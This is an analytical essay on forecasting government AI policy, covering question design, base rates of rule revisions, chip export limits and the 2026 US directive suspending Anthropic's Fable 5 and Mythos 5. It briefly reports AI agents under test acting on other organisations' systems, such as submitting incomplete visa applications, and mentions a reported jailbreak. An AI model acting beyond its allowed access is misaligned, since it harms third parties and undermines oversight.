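Resolution criteria often exclude measures against a single firm. RAND's question on export controls up to 31 July 2026 required controls that "apply broadly" and are not limited to one country or entity, so the directive to Anthropic could not count. The user-written Manifold question *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* (2026) is much broader. It resolves yes on any new binding US restriction on another American model, even one that the government later rescinds. It accepts the developer's own confirmation or credible reporting as evidence, which also helps when a restriction is kept secret. Its probability was 52% in June. Under such broad criteria, a minor rule barring one model from one country would count as much as a worldwide shutdown.

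Developers' promises raise a related problem. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* describes an attempt to write a question on whether AI companies would break their safety commitments. The frameworks of the time were often too vague. One listed measures that "may" apply, and another promised to make theft of a model "unlikely" without saying how unlikely. The essay proposes counting only actions that follow words such as "will" or "shall" and that are conditions for continuing, and treating a formal weakening of the promise as a breach. Without the second rule, a company could avoid a breach by rewriting its promise just before reaching the threshold.

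### A family of questions

A single broad question looks like an easy way around these gaps. One on Metaculus, which Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) quotes, covers any federal "law, regulation, or executive order" that mandates safety checks before January 2029. It is harder for a response to escape such a wording, but a yes would not say which instrument the government had used or whether it was still in force. A forecaster can get both kinds of information by writing several linked questions:

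1. Name the measure, the jurisdiction, the date and the evidence that will settle a dispute.
2. Ask about adoption, separately for each instrument that the government might use and once for any of them.
3. Ask whether the measure will be in force on the date.
4. Ask about enforcement, for instance whether an authority will fine a developer or block a release.
5. Ask about reversal by anyone with the power to do it. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025), for example, asked whether a court would block any part of California's frontier AI act.
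6. Check that the probabilities are consistent.

The drawback of asking more questions is that each one attracts fewer forecasters, and markets with few traders make mistakes. Manifold's question on a national law gave a 69% chance of a law before 2029 and a 66% chance of one before 2030. These can't both be right, because any law passed before 2029 is also passed before 2030.

Checks of this kind work only if one question contains the other. In May 2026, Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, which counts only statutes, stood at 28%, above the 26% for the ACX question, which counts executive orders as well. Both prices could be right despite the apparent inconsistency, because Polymarket also accepts limits on particular uses of AI, such as dealing with customers, and the ACX question does not.

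The chance of at least one binding response lies between the probability of the most likely instrument and the sum of the probabilities of all the instruments. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives 5% for a statute, 8% for a regulation, 12% for a binding executive order and 30% for a directive. The chance of any binding response is then between 30% and 55%, so using the 5% for a statute in its place would greatly understate it.

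For a full example, take a hypothetical federal requirement to test every model above 10^26 FLOP before release. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| Question | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the government adopt the requirement before 1 January 2029? | 40% | 40% |
| Will the requirement be in force on 31 December 2028? | 35% | 25% |
| Will an authority fine a developer or block a release under it by then? | 10% | 10% |
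| Will anyone repeal, suspend or stop enforcing it by then? | 15% | 8% |
| Will it be law by then but not yet have taken effect? | Not asked | 7% |

The first answers are inconsistent, although each looks reasonable alone because none exceeds the 40% for adoption. A requirement that the government has dropped cannot also be in force, ignoring the chance that it comes back, so the probabilities of those two outcomes can total at most 40%. Here they total 50% (35% plus 15%).

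The forecaster then asks what would happen after adoption. If an adopted requirement has a one-in-five chance of being reversed, reversal accounts for 8 points of the 40% chance of adoption. Another 7 points cover a requirement that passes too late to take effect by the end of 2028. That leaves a 25% chance of a requirement in force. The chance that an adopted requirement is in force on that date falls from 87.5% to 62.5%, although the forecast for adoption is unchanged. The one-in-five figure is invented, and someone making a real forecast would estimate it from the record of similar rules.

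## How often rules and numerical limits are revised

A forecaster can replace the invented one-in-five figure with a base rate by collecting a set of similar rules, called a reference class, and recording how many of them governments changed and how long each one lasted. The AI rules adopted since 2023 are the closest in subject, but they are few and recent. Limits on computer exports, public debt and ozone-depleting chemicals are less closely related to AI but have longer records, which show what governments do when growth or technology reaches a numerical limit set in law.

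### AI rules since 2023

The table measures each rule's age from the day it became law or, for the EU AI Act, the day it entered into force. A revision can loosen or tighten a rule. The last column gives the months until the first revision, or until the start of December 2026 if there has been none. The AI Act has three rows because legislators treated its parts differently.

| Rule | Became law | Duties due to start | What happened | Months to first revision |
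|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, with reporting above 10^26 FLOP | 30 October 2023 | January 2024 | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | 15 |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | 1 February 2026 | Legislators postponed it in August 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 | 15 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2026 for most | The EU postponed the duties in July 2026 | 24 |
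| EU AI Act: banned practices | 1 August 2024 | 2 February 2025 | The EU added new bans in July 2026 | 24 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025 | Threshold and start date unchanged | None in 28 |
| California's SB 1047 | Never | None | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Not counted |
| AI Diffusion Framework | 15 January 2025 | 15 May 2025 | The Commerce Department abandoned it on 13 May 2025 | 4 |
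| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In force | None in 14 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027, after a delay | Legislators amended it in March 2026 | 3 |

When the 10^26 FLOP figure was new, people expected governments to raise it gradually. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that it was "intended to rise over time" so that it would affect only a small number of systems. Four months later, President Trump revoked the executive order that had introduced it. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order among 78 orders and memoranda he revoked on his first day, including measures on immigration, Arctic oil leasing and vaccination. Nothing in the text suggests that anyone had weighed whether 10^26 was the right number. The new administration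 also rescinded the Diffusion Framework, and the Bureau of Industry and Security promised a replacement in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).

Colorado's legislators took much longer to revise their AI act. They had discussed changes since the governor signed it, but according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025), they could agree only on a five-month delay, which Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* put into law. The replacement then passed quickly. According to the bill history in Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it was introduced on 1 May 2026 and won final passage on 9 May, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The governor had 30 days to decide and signed it on 14 May (CBS News,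 *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

Colorado repealed its AI act before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one. The original would have regulated "high-risk" systems and given their developers a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The new act requires companies to tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, and to offer human review of adverse decisions. It takes effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

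One could fairly treat the signing of New York's RAISE Act and its amendment as a single decision, because the amendment was foreseeable from the day the act became law. When Governor Hochul signed the bill, she criticised its lack of specificity in a memorandum and had already agreed on changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53, capped penalties at $1 million per violation and delayed enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates their introduction to 6 January, less than three weeks after the signing.

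The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time. It moves the duties on high-risk systems in areas such as employment to December 2027, and those on AI in regulated products to August 2028. It also softens a duty that already applied. Companies had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they need only take measures to support that knowledge. But it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A forecast that covered only whether the EU would "weaken the AI Act" would have missed this ban.

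The EU kept its threshold for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 survived despite pressure. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* reports that the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute.

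### From a count to a probability

Leaving out SB 1047, which never became law, the table has eight rules and six first revisions. The last column adds up to 127 months, or 10.6 rule-years (one rule standing for one year). In general, k revisions in T rule-years give

yearly rate = k/T

This rate, called a hazard rate, is 6/10.6, or 0.57 a year. It still has to be converted to a probability. Multiplying it by two years would give 113%, because that method can count the same rule's first revision twice.

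To get a probability, divide the year into short periods. A rate of 0.57 a year is a chance of about 4.7% each month, so a rule has a 95.3% chance of getting through any one month unrevised and a chance of 0.953^12, or 56%, of getting through twelve. The chance of a revision within the year is therefore about 44%. Dividing the year into days and then hours brings the answer to 43%, which is what the exact formula gives:

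chance of revision within t years = 1 − exp(−kt/T)

Here exp is the exponential function. For two years the chance is 1 − exp(−1.13), or 68%.

Six revisions are a small sample. The usual 95% interval for a count of six runs from 2.2 to 13.1, and dividing by 10.6 gives yearly rates of 0.21 to 1.23. These rates imply a 19% to 71% chance of a revision within one year and a 34% to 92% chance within two. These ranges are too narrow because the calculation treats the six revisions as independent. One administration ended two of the rules, and one European regulation changed two others, so the sample is closer to four political decisions than to six.

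The way one counts also moves the estimate.

| Way of counting | Revisions | Rule-years | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 6 | 10.6 | 43% |
| Treat the AI Act as one law | 5 | 6.3 | 55% |
| Ignore the new European bans | 5 | 10.9 | 37% |
| Start New York's clock at the amendment | 5 | 11.0 | 37% |

Which count to use depends on the question. A forecaster needs the first count to estimate whether a rule will change in any way, but should leave out the new bans when estimating whether it will be weakened.

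However, no government raised or lowered the number in any of the five rules that set a compute threshold in FLOP: the executive order, the Diffusion Framework, the AI Act's part on general-purpose models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. These rules stood for about six rule-years in total, during which governments abolished the rule, delayed the duties attached to the threshold or left everything alone.

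With no revisions, the formula gives a rate of zero, which is not credible. The "rule of three" gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 3/T, where T is the number of rule-years observed. For six rule-years, the upper bound is 0.5 changes a year, or a 39% chance of a change within a year. Governments have so far revised the rules in other ways, but the record is too short to show that compute thresholds are stable.

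Legal procedure limits how soon a threshold can change, which helps with short-term forecasts. If the European Commission changes the AI Act's number by delegated act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The probability that the number will change within eight weeks should therefore be close to zero unless the Commission has already adopted such an act. An ordinary amendment takes longer. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission published the package containing the July changes on 19 November 2025, so they took eight months even with a deadline approaching. In California, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The recommendation isn't binding, but it gives legislators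 a regular occasion to reconsider the law.

### Famous cases and approaching deadlines

These rules are well known partly because people fought over them, and disputed rules are more likely to change. The list therefore leaves out rules that drew less attention. If, hypothetically, twelve less famous AI rules had each stood for two years without revision, adding them would leave k at six and raise T to 34.6, which would reduce the estimated chance of revision within a year from 43% to 16%. The formula cannot correct for this omission. The remedy is to define the reference class before looking at outcomes, for instance as every binding rule since 2023 that contains a compute threshold, and then to search for all of them.

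SB 1047 never became law, so it doesn't belong in estimates of how long adopted rules last, but anyone forecasting whether a bill will become law has to count it as a failure.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, but the rate seems to rise as compliance dates approach. The Commerce Department abandoned the Diffusion Framework two days before companies would have had to comply. The EU's postponement entered into force six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Colorado's governor signed the replacement act less than seven weeks before the old act's already postponed start date.

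Of the 127 months, 70 fell before the rules' duties began and included four revisions, while 57 fell afterwards and included two. The chance of a revision within a year is therefore 50% before duties begin and 34% after. Chance could easily produce that difference in so small a sample, but it also has a plausible explanation. As the start date approaches, companies see what compliance will cost and officials find out whether they are ready. Few companies have paid to comply by then, so postponement disappoints few of them. Once the duties apply, the companies that have complied have less to gain from repeal. The 2023 executive order is the only rule in the table that a government weakened or abolished after its duties began. This leaves aside the European training duty, which has no row of its own.

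A rule with a fixed number can still come under growing pressure to change long after it takes effect. AI rules are too recent to show much of this, but export controls on computers have been around long enough to show it.

### Computers and chips at the export limit

In the 1990s the United States required licences to export powerful computers to certain countries. It measured power in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. The limits below applied to military buyers in a group of countries that included China, India and Russia. Civilian buyers there had a higher limit until August 2000, when the two limits were merged.

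| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 3.3 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 1.9 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 2.2 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The MTOPS limit rose 95-fold in six years, or about 2.1-fold a year. Congress had tried to slow such increases with a 1997 law requiring presidents to give 180 days' notice, but later cut the notice period to 60 days. In a 2002 report, *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls*, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, criticised the latest increase. But presidents of both parties had raised the limit, and in 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

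Five increases in six years average 0.83 a year, but they were unevenly spread, with none in the first three and a half years and five in the next two and a half. In June 1999, a forecaster who used only the record since 1996 would have counted no increases (k = 0). The better evidence was that ordinary business computers on sale at the time were approaching the limit. Dividing the period exactly where the increases began exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because that date was known only in hindsight. Still, a forecaster can track how many products are close to a limit, and should expect the hazard rate to rise as that number does.

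The US government first responded to AI chips that stayed just within its export limits by tightening the limits. Its October 2022 rule restricted sales to China of chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a connection speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The processing score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second.

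In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection-speed test, which brought the A800 under export controls. It also added limits based on performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose processing score of about 2,370 was below the 2,400 at which one of the new limits started.

The later changes did not alter these numbers. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway, and in July it agreed to grant licences. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, whose score is more than three times 4,800, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026. The government thus revised its rules at least four times in a little over three years, tightening them twice and loosening them twice. The trend in chip performance would have helped to predict the first tightening,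 but would have been little help in predicting the reversals of 2025, which depended on trade negotiations and Nvidia's access to the president.

### Bunching below a threshold

The A800 and the H20 are examples of bunching, in which firms stay just below a threshold to avoid the consequences of crossing it. Economists have measured bunching best in French labour law, where many duties, such as setting up certain worker committees, begin when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen's *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but the paper found more firms than this pattern predicts just below 50 employees and fewer than it predicts just above. From the size of this distortion, it estimated that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour.

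Some of the bunching may come from how firms report their headcounts rather than from their actual size. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues reported in 2022 that it is much weaker in payroll records than in the headcounts firms declare themselves. Reported compute near a threshold could be distorted in the same way, because developers calculate their own FLOP and have some choice about what to include.

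The French method would also work for AI models. Suppose, for illustration, that the distribution of models elsewhere predicts 20 models in the range just below 10^25 FLOP and 15 in the range just above, but observers find 26 and 9. Developers have probably reduced the compute they used or reported for six models to stay below the threshold. Six missing models would barely change a forecast of 165 above the threshold, but they give a regulator who notices them a reason to lower the number or change the measure, as the Commerce Department did after the A800. French legislators instead loosened their rule with a 2019 law that made many duties start only after a firm has stayed above the threshold for five years.

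### A limit that always rises and one that tightened

The US debt ceiling sets a dollar limit on federal borrowing, so deficits repeatedly push the debt up to it. The Treasury has counted 78 times since 1960 that Congress raised, extended or redefined the limit, which is more than once a year, and there have been more since that count. In July 2025 Congress raised the limit by another $5 trillion. It is easy to forecast that Congress will eventually raise the ceiling, because otherwise the government would stop paying some of its bills. The date is harder to forecast, but it usually falls shortly before the Treasury runs out of other ways to pay the bills.

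Some numerical limits are tightened over time rather than relaxed to allow growth. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their date to 1996. Scientists had found that the damage to the ozone layer was worse than expected, and chemical companies had developed substitutes that they wanted to sell. The treaty also made tightening easy by requiring a scientific review at least every four years and allowing a two-thirds majority to adjust the cuts for chemicals already covered by the treaty without every country having to ratify the change.

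These two limits differ in how hard they are to keep within over time. Staying under the debt ceiling gets harder every month, while doing without CFCs became cheaper once substitutes existed. A forecaster should therefore ask whether an AI rule is becoming easier or harder to comply with. Testing a model before release might become cheaper as tests improve, which favours a stable or stricter rule. Keeping training runs below a fixed amount of compute becomes harder as competitors and customers expect larger models.

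### Choosing a rate for a new rule

Forecasting the hypothetical federal requirement to test models above 10^26 FLOP required an estimate of the chance that the government would reverse it after adoption. Two rules in the AI table were clearly reversed, the 2023 executive order and the Diffusion Framework, but most of the revisions were not reversals. Counting each rule until its reversal or until December 2026 gives two reversals in 13.2 rule-years, a rate of 0.15 a year. If the government adopted the requirement in the middle of 2027, the chance of reversal in the 18 months to the end of 2028 would be 1 − exp(−0.15 × 1.5), or 20%. If Colorado's replacement also counts as a reversal, the chance is 30%.

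The invented figure of one in five is close to the historical rate, though with only two reversals the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%. Both reversals followed a change of president, and the next inauguration is on 20 January 2029, three weeks after the question closes. A forecaster could therefore reasonably go below 20% for a requirement that the current administration adopted.

Extending the question by a year changes the answer a great deal. Suppose the chance of reversal by the end of 2028 is 15%, and the presidency then has a 50% chance of passing to the other party. Suppose also that, if the requirement is still in place, the chance that it is dropped during 2029 is 60% under a new president from that party and 10% otherwise. The chance of reversal by the end of 2029 is then 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 45%. A constant rate that gave 15% over the first 18 months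 would give only 24% by the same date.

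## How governments respond when AI capabilities cross a line

Base rates from earlier rules help estimate how long a measure will last, but are less useful for estimating whether a government will act when a model proves unexpectedly capable, or which power it will use. The United States faced that decision several times between April and December 2026. It went from planning voluntary review to imposing a binding restriction on one company, then back to voluntary promises, without passing a new statute on frontier models.

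### From Mythos to the June directive

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. It gave access to about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, through a $100 million programme called Project Glasswing. In the first month of testing, according to R&D World, Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, and the partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Officials therefore had public evidence of the model's abilities without waiting for an attack.

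The White House drafted an order inviting developers to share such models with the government up to 90 days before release, and scheduled a signing ceremony for 21 May. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected by phone in the hours before the ceremony. The White House called it off, and Trump said the next morning that the order would get in the way of America's lead over China. On 29 May, Lee concluded that federal AI safety regulation was "on indefinite hold".

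Four days later, Trump signed the order in private (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the May draft "nearly identical" to the signed order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable differences. The signed order cut the review period from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, and it added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the framework's drafters had to consult. The drafters had until 1 August to finish, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

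In the second week of June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Mondaq (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

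Anthropic complied but objected publicly. It said the letter gave no details of the danger, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. The company added that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

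The restriction ended in two steps. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a limited set of vetted users return to Mythos 5, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in a letter that Fortune (2026) describes. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, but Business Standard described Mythos 5 as still restricted to specific partners. Both accounts can be right, because a developer may keep limiting access to a model after the government lifts its controls. Anyone writing a forecasting question about "the restriction on Mythos 5" would have needed to specify whether it covered the government's controls or the developer's own limits.

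The administration treated OpenAI more gently. According to reports cited by Mondaq, it asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a smaller group of approved organisations while officials looked into security concerns. OpenAI delayed the wider release without any published directive.

### The return to voluntary promises

Over the summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) caused several incidents on other organisations' computer systems. In one, agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and stop it happening again.

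The White House responded more broadly on 29 September, reaching an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised to monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and to prevent the models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. They also promised outside audits, board oversight and an internal team to check those controls. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

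Five days later Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Clayton in charge. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Sacks, who had helped stop the May ceremony, is an external participant. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

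On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. Reuters reports that the companies committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. The task force has 120 days to report, so its report is due around 1 February.

Alongside these domestic steps, the United States held talks with China. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations. Within a week, the two governments had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, The Express Tribune's *China says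 dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before Trump's November trip to China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave aims that included sharing good practice on testing advanced models and opening a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

After the trip to China, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also said in China that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The talks have so far produced a channel and an oral understanding, and neither would count as a treaty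 or a binding limit in a forecasting question.

### What a forecaster could have known on 11 June

The day before the directive, a forecaster could have known enough to give such a step more than a negligible probability, though nobody outside the government could have predicted the date.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, could already require a company to get a licence for exports of a particular product by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had sent such letters to Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China. According to Mondaq, no government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model before, so the base rate for that exact use was zero. The Nvidia letters were a better guide than that to what the department could do.

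The June order had not changed this power. The order authorises no mandatory licence, but a later section of the White House's published text preserves departments' existing legal authority.

The Commerce Department could also act alone. Lee reports that on 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, so officials had already shown some willingness to limit who used Mythos.

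Industry opposition had just delayed and weakened one order, but opponents of that order knew when the ceremony would take place. The directive gave Anthropic 90 minutes, and other companies apparently had no notice. Organised opposition should therefore greatly lower the forecast probability of measures that officials announce in advance, but have much less effect on the forecast for measures they can take within hours. Opposition can still make a measure end sooner. Anthropic spent much of June arguing its case in Washington, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued the government.

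A second letter was enough to undo the first. Officials are more likely to adopt a measure they can reverse easily, and more likely to end it soon, because they can restrict a model while unsure about a danger and investigate afterwards. Suppose an official sees a 5% chance of a $10 billion loss if a model stays available, which is an expected loss of $500 million. If a shutdown costs $20 million a day, nineteen days cost $380 million and seem worthwhile, while a year costs $7.3 billion and does not.

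### The capability or the dispute with Anthropic

In a separate dispute, Anthropic had tried to limit how the military used its models, and the government had responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. On the night of the directive, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) raised the possibility that the directive was "political retribution". Business Standard also considered whether the administration was strong-arming a company it disliked.

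Good evidence supports this reading. The directive named only Anthropic's models, and the company received no written explanation. Anthropic also says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what the reported jailbreak did. If the capability alone had worried officials, they would have had reason to look at OpenAI as well.

The best evidence that the administration wasn't simply acting on a grudge against Anthropic is that it also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The terms for lifting the controls also concerned security. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to detect and address security problems proactively, and Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards. The lawsuit over the supply-chain designation was still running when the controls ended, so the government did not hold out for a settlement.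 But officials who wanted to punish Anthropic could also have used security terms to end the affair without embarrassment. The Next Web adds that an alleged China link and competitive pressure may have played a part, though it is unclear how large.

A forecaster can weigh these facts by asking how likely each would be under either reading. The figures below are illustrative.

| Fact | If capability was the main reason | If the dispute was the main reason | Ratio |
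|---|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic received a directive | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| The administration asked OpenAI to stagger a release | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Controls ended while the lawsuit continued | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 2.25, so a forecaster who began with even odds would put the probability of the capability reading at 2.25/3.25, or 69%. This matters for the next forecast because, as Albergotti explains, other developers would face the same restrictions if the directive was policy. Suppose the chance of a directive after another developer releases a comparable model is 20% under the capability reading and 3% under the dispute reading. The combined chance is 0.69 × 0.20 + 0.31 × 0.03, or about 15%.

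Both readings could be partly true. Concern about cyber capability probably explains why officials intervened with two developers in the same month, and the dispute may explain why one received a request and the other a legal order. If so, a company's relations with the administration are more useful for predicting which instrument the government will use than for predicting whether it will intervene at all.

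Albergotti also suggests that Anthropic may have overstated the danger and that the government believed the company. Officials react to what they think a model can do, and a developer's warnings are among their main sources of information. A company that announces that its model is too dangerous to release makes a government response more likely, whether or not the warning is accurate.

### Two theories of sudden policy change

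In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments take up some problems and neglect others. He distinguished three "streams" that develop largely independently: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists have ready, and political conditions such as elections and public mood. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change allows someone to join all three. The window usually closes soon, so a proposal has a much better chance if it is ready beforehand.

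In April 2026, a forecaster using Kingdon's theory would have seen a striking new problem, a modest proposal for voluntary review and an administration hostile to regulation. They would probably have predicted a small measure along the lines already drafted, or nothing. The June order fits that prediction well, as does its near-failure in May. In Kingdon's terms, Lee's mistake was to treat one objection as the end of the policy window when the problem and the draft both remained.

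Kingdon's theory fits the directive less well. Nobody seems to have campaigned to bar foreign nationals from a commercial chatbot. One could call the export-control letter a proposal that was already available, but with such a loose definition the theory would fit almost any action after the fact.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued instead that a small group of officials and interests controls an issue for long periods, helped by the issue's favourable public image, and responds to complaints with minor adjustments. If that image changes, critics can take the issue to other institutions, attention attracts more attention, and policy changes abruptly. In later work on US budgets, they and their colleagues found many tiny changes, few moderate ones and more very large ones than a bell curve would produce.

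Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration had treated frontier AI mainly as a matter of innovation and competition with China. Mythos helped make it a matter of national security, and officials responsible for cybersecurity and export controls gained influence. A forecaster using Baumgartner and Jones's theory would have expected little government action for a long time, then an unusually large step by an institution new to the issue. The directive fits that pattern, but the theory does not predict its date or target.

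It also implies that actions come in bursts. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of quarters are calm and have a 2% chance of binding action, while 5% are turbulent and have a 40% chance. The average chance is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 3.9%. Once a binding action occurs, the chance that the quarter is turbulent rises from 5% to 0.020/0.039, or 51%. If conditions persist into the next quarter, the chance of another binding action is 0.51 × 0.40 + 0.49 × 0.02, or about 21%. A forecaster who kept using the average would underestimate that chance by a factor of more than five.

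The autumn of 2026 fits this account poorly, because under it an abrupt change should settle into a new arrangement. Instead, the controls ended within three weeks, and by September the president was encouraging companies to police themselves. Security officials kept their influence, however, since the head of the intelligence community now runs the task force. That may matter if there is another serious incident.

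Both theories are easier to apply in hindsight. Kingdon's is more useful for planned measures, because some windows open on schedule. The next window is likely to open in early 2027, when the task force reports, the accord's deadlines fall and a new Congress begins work. Stronger measures also have support in Congress, where Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development. Baumgartner and Jones's theory is more useful as a reason not to give unprecedented actions a probability near zero.

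### The European Union and China

Legislators fixed the European Commission's powers and dates in advance, so a forecaster knows who decides, the earliest date for a fine and the maximum penalty. None of this was clear in Washington on 11 June. The Commission also has to justify its measures under the AI Act and defend them in court. An overnight shutdown by letter is less likely in Brussels than in Washington, but a restriction there would probably last longer.

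China's government has fewer public constraints. In the summer of 2026, its commerce ministry reportedly called in major technology companies to discuss whether and how to restrict exports of their best models, according to Business Standard. Officials had already told the developer Moonshot AI to get approval before taking foreign venture capital. Legal scholars had met to frame a law that might let the state keep frontier systems in the country or withhold them from the public.

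These reports show only that officials were considering limits. Restrictions would weaken the economic influence China has gained from cheap models that foreigners can use and adapt. They might also be meant to protect technology for commercial reasons that have little to do with danger, and Business Standard does not settle which motive is stronger. A forecasting question about China should therefore count any export limit on a frontier model, and a separate question should cover whether the government cites safety. The earliest evidence may come from the companies, since officials can instruct them privately.

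### A five-step procedure

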